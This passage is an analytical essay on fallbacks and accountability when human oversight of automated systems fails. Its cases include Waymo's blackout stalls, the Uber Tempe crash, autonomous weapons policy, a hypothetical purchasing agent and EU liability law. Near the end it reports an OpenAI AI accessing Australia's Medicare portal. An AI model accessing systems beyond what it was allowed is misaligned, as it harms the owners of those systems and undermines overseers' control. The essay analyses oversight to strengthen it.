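The ten seconds are a minimum that protects the driver from a sudden stop, and the provision sets no maximum. Events that the car knows about in advance, such as its motorway exit, create an indirect limit, because the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before the exit even if the driver never responds. At 130 km/h and the same rate of braking, the demand must come at least 520 metres before the exit.

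The take-over studies showed that some drivers need more than ten seconds, but they can still take over during the manoeuvre by steering or braking. A driver who just takes hold of the wheel regains control only if the car also confirms that he is attentive, for instance by detecting that he is looking at the road ahead.

If the car can't reach a better place, it stops in its own lane, which may be very dangerous on a motorway. That is presumably why the regulation allows speeds above 60 km/h only for systems that can change lanes during the manoeuvre.

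### Vehicles with no driver to call on

Regulation 157 relies on someone being in the driving seat. On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. The rules are a UN Regulation, numbered 185 according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), and a parallel Global Technical Regulation. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a blog post from a car security company, notes that they cover vehicles without a "fallback user", so manufacturers of those vehicles can't rely on asking a driver to take over.

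Manufacturers must have a safety management system, test their vehicles in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and monitor them after sale, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). They must also write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, contrasts the draft's approach with a single, clear-cut performance metric.

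A manufacturer will therefore presumably have to justify its choice of fallback to an assessor, so the result will depend on the assessor's expertise and willingness to ask difficult questions.

The new regulation probably doesn't apply yet. Regulation 157 entered into force about seven months after its adoption, and a similar interval would bring the new one into force around January 2027.

### The San Francisco power cut

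An assessor should ask what happens when every vehicle needs help at once. On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco (Hoodline, 2025). At one point 130,000 customers had no electricity, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025), and videos showed driverless Waymo taxis stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

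*WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?* (Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell, 2025) reports that some of Waymo's hundreds of cars in the city stalled in junctions and blocked main roads, and that at least one city official said they had obstructed emergency vehicles.

Waymo gave its explanation three days later in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes request confirmation from a person that it is safe to go. On the day of the disruption, they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. Requests rose so sharply that a backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo didn't say how many cars stopped or how long they waited, so outsiders can't easily check how much of the disruption the backlog caused.

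Waiting for confirmation is a sensible fallback for one car at one junction, but a power cut makes hundreds of cars request it at the same time. The earlier formulas for waiting times assume that alerts arrive independently, which they didn't in this case.

An invented example shows how quickly such a system can fail. Four people answer requests from 400 cars, taking 30 seconds for each, so together they can answer eight a minute. Each car normally sends a request about once every two hours, so the staff are busy less than half the time and only about two cars are waiting for an answer at any moment.

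In a power cut, each car needs an answer after every six minutes of driving. The staff can still answer only eight requests a minute, which keeps 8 × 6 = 48 cars moving at a time. The other 352 are stopped, and each waits about 44 minutes for an answer.

Doubling the staff to eight would still leave 304 cars stopped. The company would need about 31 people to keep up, and most of them would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. Letting one answer cover every car in the same situation would be far more effective. If each answer released ten cars, the original four people could keep up.

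Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) points out that some of the stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have had to move particular cars first. Remote assistance that treats each car separately is badly suited to this.

Waymo eventually paused its service in the area and told its cars to pull over, then brought them back to its depots in waves. It now gives the whole fleet information about power cuts so that cars can more decisively cross junctions where the traffic lights are out. It also promised to improve its emergency procedures and its training for first responders. It said the confirmation checks dated from its early deployment and that it was adapting them to its current scale.

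The main remedy is thus to ask people less often. This may well be right, because a confirmation that arrives too late protects nobody. But it removes a human check on some crossings. Waymo should publish how often its staff had told a car not to go, because removing the check matters little if they almost never did.

The California Public Utilities Commission, which issues permits for carrying passengers, said it was looking into the incident. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles had drafted the rules it adopted in April 2026 before the incident. Their two-minute limit for directing a fleet out of an emergency zone would help in another blackout. But their 30-second limits apply when officials contact the company, not when a car is waiting for an answer from the company's staff.

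Automated-vehicle safety specialists Philip Koopman and Missy Cummings want extra permit requirements once a fleet passes a certain size, according to a Reuters report carried by LexisNexis (2025). Koopman warned that an earthquake would have been a more serious test. Their proposal seems sensible, because testing one car wouldn't have revealed this problem. The same goes for AI agents. If a cloud service fails and 500 customers' agents all pause and alert the same help desk, someone should already have calculated how long the last customer will wait.

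### Weapons that lose contact

A weapon may lose contact with its operator because an enemy is jamming the radio link. Current US policy on this is in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

The directive requires testing and other measures to provide sufficient confidence that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons will finish an engagement within a timeframe and geographic area consistent with the commander's and operator's intentions. A weapon that can't do so must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing, so it must end the engagement if no operator answers.

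Scharre (2023), who led the drafting of the 2012 version, writes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that the directive keeps that version's time limit and adds a geographic one. He concludes that the department can't field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. He also notes that the 2012 text required measures to "ensure" the result, so "sufficient confidence" is a softer standard. The directive doesn't give a number of minutes or kilometres.

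Unlike a stop command, a time limit works without a radio link. AI companies could copy the idea. If the purchasing agent's login expired every hour unless the duty officer renewed it, the agent would lose access soon after she fell asleep.

The Department of Defense's 2012 version also required that semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms not select and engage new targets by themselves if the communications link failed or deteriorated. The current version has no such rule. It mentions degraded communications only in its definition of "failure", which lists them as a possible cause. Human Rights Watch (2023) observes that the department repeated this list from the earlier text.

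Under the current definitions, a drone that could choose new targets after losing its link would be an autonomous weapon. It would normally need approval from three senior officials before development and again before use. Some systems are exempt, including some defences against incoming missiles, and the deputy secretary can waive the review in urgent cases. Approval by officials is harder for outsiders to check than a rule about what the weapon does when the link fails.

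There is a serious military argument for letting weapons continue after they lose contact with their operators. An article in War on the Rocks argues that autonomy is increasingly critical because US forces may have to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. An enemy could also easily stop a weapon that shut down whenever it lost its link, by cutting that link. The directive's definition of failure reflects the drawback of stopping, since it rules out minimising risk by never engaging a target. The argument for continuing is much weaker when the weapon may have malfunctioned, because nobody can correct it without a link.

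The text may change soon. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of US Senator Ruben Gallego. In a letter about the order, Gallego (2026) expresses concern about weaker safeguards. The deadline passed in early September, but the department doesn't appear to have published a new version by early October.

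### A fallback for the purchasing agent

The company with the purchasing agent can tolerate a loss of 6,000 euros, or 12 duplicate orders. Its rule might read:

- An order is suspect if it repeats the item, quantity and supplier of an earlier order from the last 24 hours.
- After 12 suspect orders within 24 hours, the purchasing system blocks all further orders from the agent.
- The duty officer gets an alert at the third suspect order and another when the block begins. If she doesn't acknowledge the second within ten minutes, the duty manager gets it.
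- If neither responds, the block stays in place.
- Only the duty officer or the duty manager can restart the agent. They must use their own login and record what caused the duplicates.

Orders go out every 20 seconds, so the twelfth and last duplicate goes out three minutes and 40 seconds after the first, and the loss stops at 6,000 euros. When the company relied on people alone, they took 14 minutes to respond, and it lost 21,000 euros. Now, even if nobody responded until morning, the company would lose no more to duplicates.

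The count and the block have to be in the purchasing system, where the agent can't change them. An instruction to pause after 12 duplicates would be no more reliable than Yue's instruction to confirm before acting.

If the fault is still there when the agent restarts, every restart costs another 6,000 euros. The company could set the count to nine after a restart, so that three more duplicates would block the agent again. The held orders should stay on hold until someone has checked them, or the restart might release hundreds of duplicates at once.

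The approval is tied to a named person so that one person looks at the problem before the agent resumes. A shared login would defeat this, because each person could assume the other had checked.

The rule catches only duplicates. It would miss an order for 40 desks instead of four, so the company still needs a limit on total spending. A hospital would need an exception for urgent supplies, perhaps a short list of items that the agent can keep ordering in small quantities during a hold.

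### The cost of false holds

A lower threshold reduces the loss from a real fault but interrupts more legitimate work. Suppose the agent places 200 correct orders a day and one in 100 happens to repeat an earlier one, which makes two false suspects a day on average. If these are independent, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of reaching a threshold of *n* on a given day is

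1 − Σ e^(−2) 2^*k* / *k*!, summed from *k* = 0 to *n* − 1

| Suspect orders before the hold | Loss from a real fault | False holds |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,500 euros | About 118 a year |
| 6 | 3,000 euros | About 6 a year |
| 9 | 4,500 euros | About one every 12 years |
| 12 | 6,000 euros | About one every 2,000 years |

Twelve is only the highest threshold the company can afford. On these figures, six might be better, because it halves the loss in exchange for a false hold every two months.

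In practice there would be more false holds than this, because legitimate repeats tend to cluster. When the company opens a new office, the agent may correctly place 20 identical orders in an afternoon. Staff who know about the opening could raise the threshold for that day, as long as one of them signs for the change and the threshold resets automatically.

A needless hold on stationery does little harm, but a car that stops on a motorway because it wrongly detects that its driver is asleep may cause a crash. That is a good reason for Regulation 157 to require warnings first. False holds also change how people behave. If the agent stops 118 times a year for no reason, the duty officer will learn to restart it without looking, or her manager will ask someone to switch the hold off. Recording whether each hold was justified would help them decide how to move the threshold.

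### When silence can count as approval

If a system goes ahead unless someone vetoes the action in time, silence counts as approval. But the overseer may be silent because she has read the message and agrees, or because she is asleep, her battery is flat or the message never arrived.

Suppose approvers catch 60% of the wrong payments they review, but 30% of requests go unread at night. If the system approves unread requests by default, the company stops 0.7 × 60% = 42% of wrong payments. Refusing them by default also blocks the 30% that nobody reviewed, which raises the total to 72%, but it delays 30% of correct payments until morning.

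Letting a system act when no one responds also helps attackers. A fraudster who knows that payments go out after ten minutes without a response can keep the approver busy by flooding her phone with alerts, and doesn't have to deceive her.

Silence should therefore never count as approval for an irreversible action. But waiting can also cause irreversible harm, for example when a diabetic patient needs insulin or a car's driver is unconscious. In such cases, it is better for someone to approve a limited action in advance, when they have time to think. A doctor can set an insulin pump's background rate, and regulators can examine a car's stopping manoeuvre before anyone buys the car. The system can then take the approved action without waiting for a response.

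For trivial actions, treating silence as approval is often sensible. An agent might propose archiving old newsletters and do it a day later if the user hasn't objected. Requiring an answer would waste the user's time and add to approval fatigue. But the action must remain reversible for longer than the user is likely to take to notice it, and the system should cap how much the agent can do this way, because many trivial actions may together have a significant effect.

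Supporters of tacit approval can also point to public administration, where it protects people from slow officials. Under the EU's Services Directive, a business that applies for a permit generally gets it automatically if the authority misses its deadline. This rule makes sense when delay harms the applicant and the authority can still inspect the business later. Waiting doesn't harm an AI agent, although it may harm the agent's owner.

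Escalation can deal with slow approvers without treating their silence as consent. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memorandum that the Pentagon's head, Pete Hegseth, signed on 28 September 2026 to speed up approvals of counter-drone equipment. The memorandum gives each approval hurdle an owner, a deadline and an escalation route. If an approver hasn't responded within 30 days, the person who made the request must notify Hegseth's front office. Similarly, the purchasing agent's rule sends the alert to the duty manager after ten minutes without a response and keeps the orders on hold.

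## Who answers when oversight fails

If the purchasing agent's duplicate orders had bankrupted the company, its creditors would want to know who should have stopped the agent. Someone claiming negligence usually has to show that a person had a duty, that the person failed to meet it, and that the loss would not have happened otherwise. Vague oversight rules make all three harder to show.

If a policy names no overseer, nobody clearly has the duty to oversee the system. The purchasing manager and the night IT desk can each say oversight was the other's job. The company may still have to compensate outsiders, but no individual, including whoever decided not to pay for a night shift, has to explain what happened.

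Lateness is hard to prove when the rules don't specify a response time. An officer who blocked the agent after 40 minutes could claim to have acted promptly, and a court would have to decide how quickly a reasonable officer would have acted. Courts can do this with expert evidence, but it is slow and expensive, and few people with a small claim would pay for it.

An overseer without adequate means to intervene can't prevent harm. If a duty officer was asleep but her login didn't work, she couldn't have prevented the loss even if she had been awake. Responsibility should then pass to whoever was supposed to give her a working login. In practice it may pass to no one, because a company that never tested the login can't tell when it stopped working.

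When a system has no fallback, blame tends to fall on whoever was present. Other people decided months earlier that the system would continue on its own, but the overseer was the last person who could have intervened. A fatal crash in Arizona is probably the best-documented example.

### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars, a converted Volvo, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat. Uber employed her to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The fullest account is the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

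| Seconds before impact | The car | The driver |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 | The laser scanner lists her as an unknown object, and the car assumes she isn't moving | Looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "unknown object" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle | Looking down |
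| 1.5 | Lists her as an unknown object partly in its lane, and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency, and holds back its brakes for one second | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounds its first alert and starts to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Starts to steer |

The car hit Herzberg at about 39 mph (63 km/h), and Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

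Whenever the car reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it never detected that she was crossing the road. It also couldn't predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its drivers for that situation.

Uber built in the one-second delay because it worried about false alarms. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², the car waited for the system to check the hazard or for the driver to take over, but it didn't alert the driver that it was waiting. After that second, it braked hard only if this could still prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gently, even though hard braking would have made the impact less severe.

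A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures suggests that if the car had braked as soon as it detected the emergency, it would have hit Herzberg at about 20 mph, half the actual speed, and she would have had a much better chance of surviving. The car was about 22 metres from her at that point. The calculation assumes that it could brake as hard as police tests showed and that the brakes would take 0.3 seconds to work.

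The alert came too late to help any driver. It gave Vasquez 0.2 seconds to react, while even the fastest groups of drivers in the take-over studies needed 0.7 seconds on average.

Vasquez could still have prevented the crash without an alert. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking. This would probably have been enough, though not by much, since drivers in the studies took about 2.7 seconds on average. But Vasquez spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards where she had put her phone, which records show was streaming a television programme throughout. Earlier in the trip, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road.

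### How Uber supervised its drivers

Uber originally put two people in each test car. In autumn 2017 it cut this to one, which allowed it to run more cars. It gave the remaining driver a tablet for recording unusual events, so the job now required looking away from the road occasionally.

A camera filmed every driver, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they identified 18 drivers who broke the ban on phones, retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. Uber told investigators that it usually checked a recording only after someone reported a possible violation. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash.

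These 18 cases should have worried Uber, because they showed that drivers were using their phones and that Uber was mostly finding out by chance. People get worse at noticing failures when a system rarely fails, and Vasquez had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. The NTSB concluded that Uber hadn't done enough to address this risk.

Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference. Tests and simulations suggest that these systems might have prevented the crash or reduced its severity. After the crash, Uber changed the frequency of its radars so that Volvo's systems could run alongside its own, put a second person back in the car, and installed cameras that alert drivers who look away for several seconds.

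Uber had therefore answered two of the four questions reasonably well before the crash. It had assigned a trained person to oversee the car, and her controls worked. But it relied on her to react within seconds to a hazard the car might not warn her about, and the car's fallback began 0.2 seconds before impact.

### Who was punished

The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision of drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The NTSB doesn't assign blame, and US law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages.

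Eight months before the report, the Yavapai County Attorney had found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, as Wamsley reports in *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*. Her letter of 4 March 2019 did not explain the decision further, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019). Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its testing programme in Arizona soon after the crash (Meyer, 2019).

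Vasquez's case took much longer. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article on the Arizona State Law Journal's website. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, more than five years after the crash, and that the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

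Her lawyers disputed that she had been watching television. They said the programme was playing on a phone on the passenger seat and she was looking at a work messaging app on another phone. They also argued that Uber should share the blame for putting her in the car alone. The prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only", which was to keep her eyes on the road.

The prosecutor's argument is hard to dismiss, but Uber designed the job, and research had long shown that people do it badly. Only Vasquez faced charges, possibly because a camera had filmed her eyes, while proving a crime by a company can require evidence of what its managers knew and decided.

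### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the person operating an automated system can absorb the blame and protect the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. She uses "moral crumple zone" for cases where people wrongly attribute responsibility to someone who had only limited control over the system.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Early news coverage blamed the operators, who had shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. But they had misleading information because the control room didn't directly show how much cooling water was in the steam generator. Managers had also tolerated a recurring fault in the filters rather than shut the reactor down.

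Elish also discusses Tempe. Within days of the crash, long before anyone had published an analysis of the software, the local police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the driver. Only the driver faced charges, although other people had chosen the braking delay, removed her colleague and left the recordings unwatched.

In other ways, the case doesn't fit the concept well. Vasquez had a working brake pedal and probably would have had enough time to use it if she had been watching the road. Elish wrote before the NTSB had finished its investigation, when it was less clear whether Vasquez had been looking at her phone or at the screen for monitoring the car. Elish also considers it part of the pattern that people go on treating the technology as faultless, but in this case the NTSB criticised the technology in detail and Uber redesigned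 it.

So Tempe seems to be a partial example, because Vasquez deserved some of the blame but was the only one criminally punished. The concept is most useful for asking whether blame matches control, since an operator can be at fault and still be blamed for other people's decisions.

Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine, which gave several patients massive overdoses in the mid-1980s. The blame fell mainly on its manufacturer. She points out that inquiries had gone on for months before the public heard about the accidents, and that the technicians had no way of knowing the machine had malfunctioned. This suggests that it helps to investigate before assigning blame in public. Elish's article is about public perceptions, not legal liability, but she argues that these perceptions can influence formal decisions.

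### Whether oversight rules make this worse

Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveys 41 policies and argues that people mostly can't oversee algorithms in the way these policies assume. It also argues that the policies do harm by making flawed algorithms look legitimate, because an agency can answer any criticism by pointing to the human who makes the final decision. The policies also shift blame from the officials and companies that chose and built the algorithm to frontline staff.

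Suppose a welfare office uses a tool that often mistakes honest claimants for fraudsters. When critics object, the office replies that a caseworker reviews every case. She has five minutes for each and can't see the data behind the tool's score. When a family wrongly loses its benefits, the office disciplines her and keeps the tool.

Supporters of oversight can reply that this argument applies only to oversight that nobody has specified or tested. If the office had to plant errors and publish how many its caseworkers caught, it could no longer treat their presence as proof that the tool was safe. A catch rate of 20% would be evidence against the tool and against the managers who kept using it. Green's own proposal is similar. Agencies would have to justify using an algorithm and provide evidence that their planned oversight works, and the public would review both before the algorithm was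 adopted.

The reply seems right about blame, provided that any rule setting a time limit also requires the company to keep the results of its drills. Precise rules also make it easier to punish the lowest-ranking person involved. If the duty officer has four minutes to block the purchasing agent and takes 14, the log will show that she was late. She needs the drill results to show that nobody could have done it faster.

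The reply is weaker on legitimacy, because testing caseworkers doesn't establish whether the state should be predicting fraud from this data at all. Someone has to decide that before it makes sense to ask how well people oversee the algorithm.

### Who is responsible for automation bias

An overseer may also fail because of how other people have designed her work. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, the provider has to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. But as Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, the bias occurs at the deployer, whose staff do the overseeing. They attribute the Act's focus on providers to EU product safety law, which mainly regulates whoever makes the product.

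Both organisations can contribute to automation bias. A provider might display a credit score in large red type before the loan officer has seen anything else about the applicant, and her bank might give her three minutes per application. Making her aware of automation bias changes neither the display nor the time limit. If she accepts a wrong score, the provider can point to the warning in its manual. The bank can reply that it trained her, as Article 26 requires, and that the Act doesn't give deployers a specific duty to prevent automation bias. Uber couldn't have argued like this, because it had developed the system and employed the driver.

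The bias is also hard to prove. A court would need to know what the loan officer would have decided without the score, and Laux and Ruschemeier note that the unbiased outcome is difficult or impossible to identify for many decisions. A pattern is easier to prove than a single case. If she had disagreed with the tool in only two of 5,000 applications and missed nine out of ten planted errors, that would be strong evidence of bias.

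Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that harmonised standards should refer to the current state of research on automation bias and hold both providers and deployers accountable. Referring to current research would let the requirements change as knowledge improves. However, findings on what reduces the bias are inconsistent, so a standard would need to do more than refer to the research, or each company could cite the studies that suit it.

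### Dividing responsibility in advance

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns much of the responsibility before any accident happens. Every vehicle authorised to drive itself must have an "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for how it drives. Some vehicles also need a person on board who is ready to take over, whom the Act calls the "user-in-charge". Vehicles that can travel without one need a licensed operator to oversee their journeys.

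While the car drives itself, the user-in-charge generally cannot be prosecuted for how it drives. If the car runs a red light, the regulator can take action against the company. The user remains responsible for other matters, such as insurance.

This immunity can end after a transition demand like the one in UN Regulation 157. The demand starts a transition period, during which the car must keep driving safely and the user keeps the immunity. When the period ends, the user becomes responsible even if she hasn't taken over. The Act also requires the car to be able to deal safely with a user who doesn't respond.

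Suppose the transition period is ten seconds. The user is immune if the car hits a cyclist six seconds after the demand, but she could face prosecution if it does so after 14 seconds. The cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, but everyone knows it beforehand. The Act doesn't set one length for all vehicles but requires the period to be long enough for the user to take control. Regulators will need to test this with distracted users, because a shorter period shifts responsibility from the company to the user.

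Under the Act, an alert 0.2 seconds before impact would not have ended a user's immunity. But the Act wouldn't have protected Vasquez, because the immunity covers only authorised vehicles, and a safety driver testing a prototype counts as its driver. The people who oversee the least reliable systems therefore get the least protection. It would be fairer to give them some protection when their employer's design or supervision contributed to the crash.

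The Act also makes it a crime for companies to withhold safety information from regulators or give them false information, and senior managers can be liable. Prosecutors can bring these charges without proving who caused a particular crash. Under a 2018 law, the insurer must compensate victims when an automated car causes an accident while driving itself, and can then reclaim the money from whoever was responsible. The government has been aiming to implement the 2024 Act fully in the second half of 2027, so courts have yet to test how well this division of responsibility works.

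### What a victim can claim in the EU

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. Manufacturers are liable for damage that a defect causes, even if they weren't negligent. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect, or as the law requires.

If an insulin pump kept calculating doses from a broken sensor because its maker had planned no fallback, the pump would probably be defective. The patient wouldn't have to find out which engineer was responsible or whether anyone had been careless.

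The Directive also makes a defect easier to prove. Once a claimant shows that the claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and if the manufacturer doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent that kind of damage. It can also ease the burden of proof when technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove. Manufacturers can rebut all these presumptions.

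Article 14 of the AI Act is probably a safety requirement of this kind, but it won't apply to medical devices until August 2028. Even then, a patient who argued that a stop control was too slow would have to show that it violated a provision that sets no time limit. If the provider had declared a response time, the patient could compare that time with the log.

Another provision makes it harder to shift the blame onto the overseer. Manufacturers can't reduce what they owe a victim by arguing that somebody else's mistake also contributed. If a defective car with an inattentive overseer injured a pedestrian, the manufacturer would have to pay in full, but might recover part of the money from the overseer or her employer.

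The Directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not property or data used only for professional purposes. It doesn't cover discrimination or purely financial loss. The rejected job applicant would therefore need to rely on equality law, and the company with the purchasing agent would need to rely on its contract with the provider.

It also does little for victims of a deployer's mistakes. If a hospital bought a good monitoring system but left nobody on duty to answer its alerts, an injured patient would usually have to claim under national law and might have to prove negligence. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make some such claims easier when they involved AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

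### Records of who did what

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Its most specific requirements are for remote biometric identification systems, whose logs must show at least when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. An investigator can therefore identify the two people who confirmed a false match.

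For other high-risk systems, Article 12 doesn't require the log to identify the overseer. A hiring tool's log might record that somebody overrode a score at 4.10 p.m. but not who did it. It might also record nothing when an alert went unanswered, although a victim may need to prove that nobody responded.

Providers and deployers generally have to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Under the Product Liability Directive, victims normally have three years to claim, starting when they could reasonably have known about the damage, the defect and who was liable. So a company could lawfully delete the most important evidence before it receives a claim. Companies should keep logs for longer when an overseer has intervened or an alert has gone unanswered.

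The draft European standard on logging, prEN 18229-1, could fill in some of this detail. ISO and IEC have been drafting a more general standard on logging for AI systems, ISO/IEC 24970. To make responsibility clear after a failure of oversight, a log should record:

- when the first sign of the problem appeared in the system's data
- when each alert went out, who received it and when they opened it
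- what the overseer did, under which login, and when it took effect
- what the system did while nobody responded
- which safety functions someone had switched off, and who did so

Even a complete log can be one-sided. In Tempe, the records showed to within a fraction of a second where the driver was looking, but Uber couldn't document how often its supervisors had checked the recordings. Investigators also need rotas, drill results and records of decisions about staffing levels. Otherwise, most of the evidence will be about the person at the controls.

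Employers could use detailed logs to monitor staff all day, which is a legitimate worry. Allowing access to the logs only for investigations, drills and a random sample of shifts would reduce this risk, and logging alerts and interventions doesn't require constant filming.

### Reporting deadlines and fines

Under Article 73 of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must report serious incidents to the authorities. It has to do so immediately once it has established that the system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely, and in any case within these limits:

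| Type of incident | Latest report after the company becomes aware |
|---|---|
| Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents, such as serious harm to health or property | 15 days |

The provider can send an incomplete report first and add to it later. It must also investigate. Until it has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This restriction is sensible because a software update could destroy the evidence.

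These deadlines start only when somebody becomes aware of the incident, so a provider that monitors its system badly may notice a problem months late and still report it on time.

A provider that breaks Article 12 or 14, or a deployer that breaks Article 26, can face a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower figure is the maximum. Giving the authorities misleading information can bring a fine of up to 7.5 million euros or 1% of turnover. Article 73 isn't on the Act's list of provisions that carry the 3% fine, so the penalty for a late report will depend largely on national law.

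Fines are easiest to justify when the breach is clear. A deployer that assigned nobody to oversee its hiring tool would have little defence, but one whose overseer took three hours to respond could argue that the Act didn't require a faster response. Fines also go to the state, so they don't compensate anyone. These provisions will have little effect until the high-risk duties start to apply in December 2027.

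### The Medicare portal

An Australian case shows how long a company can take to answer for a failure. In June 2026, AI from OpenAI accessed a portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The access takes place | 0 |
| August | OpenAI knows about it | 44 to 74 |
| 10 September | The Australian government receives a report | 84 |
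| 6 October | A parliamentary hearing examines the case | 110 |

The report came between ten and 40 days after OpenAI knew. Article 73's 15-day limit is a useful comparison, though it wouldn't apply to an incident in Australia. OpenAI would have met that limit only if it had become aware on 26 August or later. Knowing only the month is therefore not enough to judge whether the report was late by that limit. An investigator would need to know who at OpenAI first recognised the access, and on which day.

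Most of the delay probably came earlier, since at least 44 of the 84 days passed before OpenAI knew. Hugging Face, by contrast, disclosed the attack on it within five days. Unless Medicare's own staff noticed the access, the Australian government went 12 weeks unable to check what had happened, close the gap or warn anyone affected.

A committee can use a hearing to make a company explain itself in public without first proving that it broke a particular rule. But 110 days after the event, the committee's members depend heavily on what the company recorded and is willing to share. Reporting rules could help by requiring every incident report to state when the event happened, when the first sign of it appeared in the company's own records, and when an employee recognised it. If the first two dates were close together and the third was weeks later, the company would have to explain why nobody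 was checking its records.
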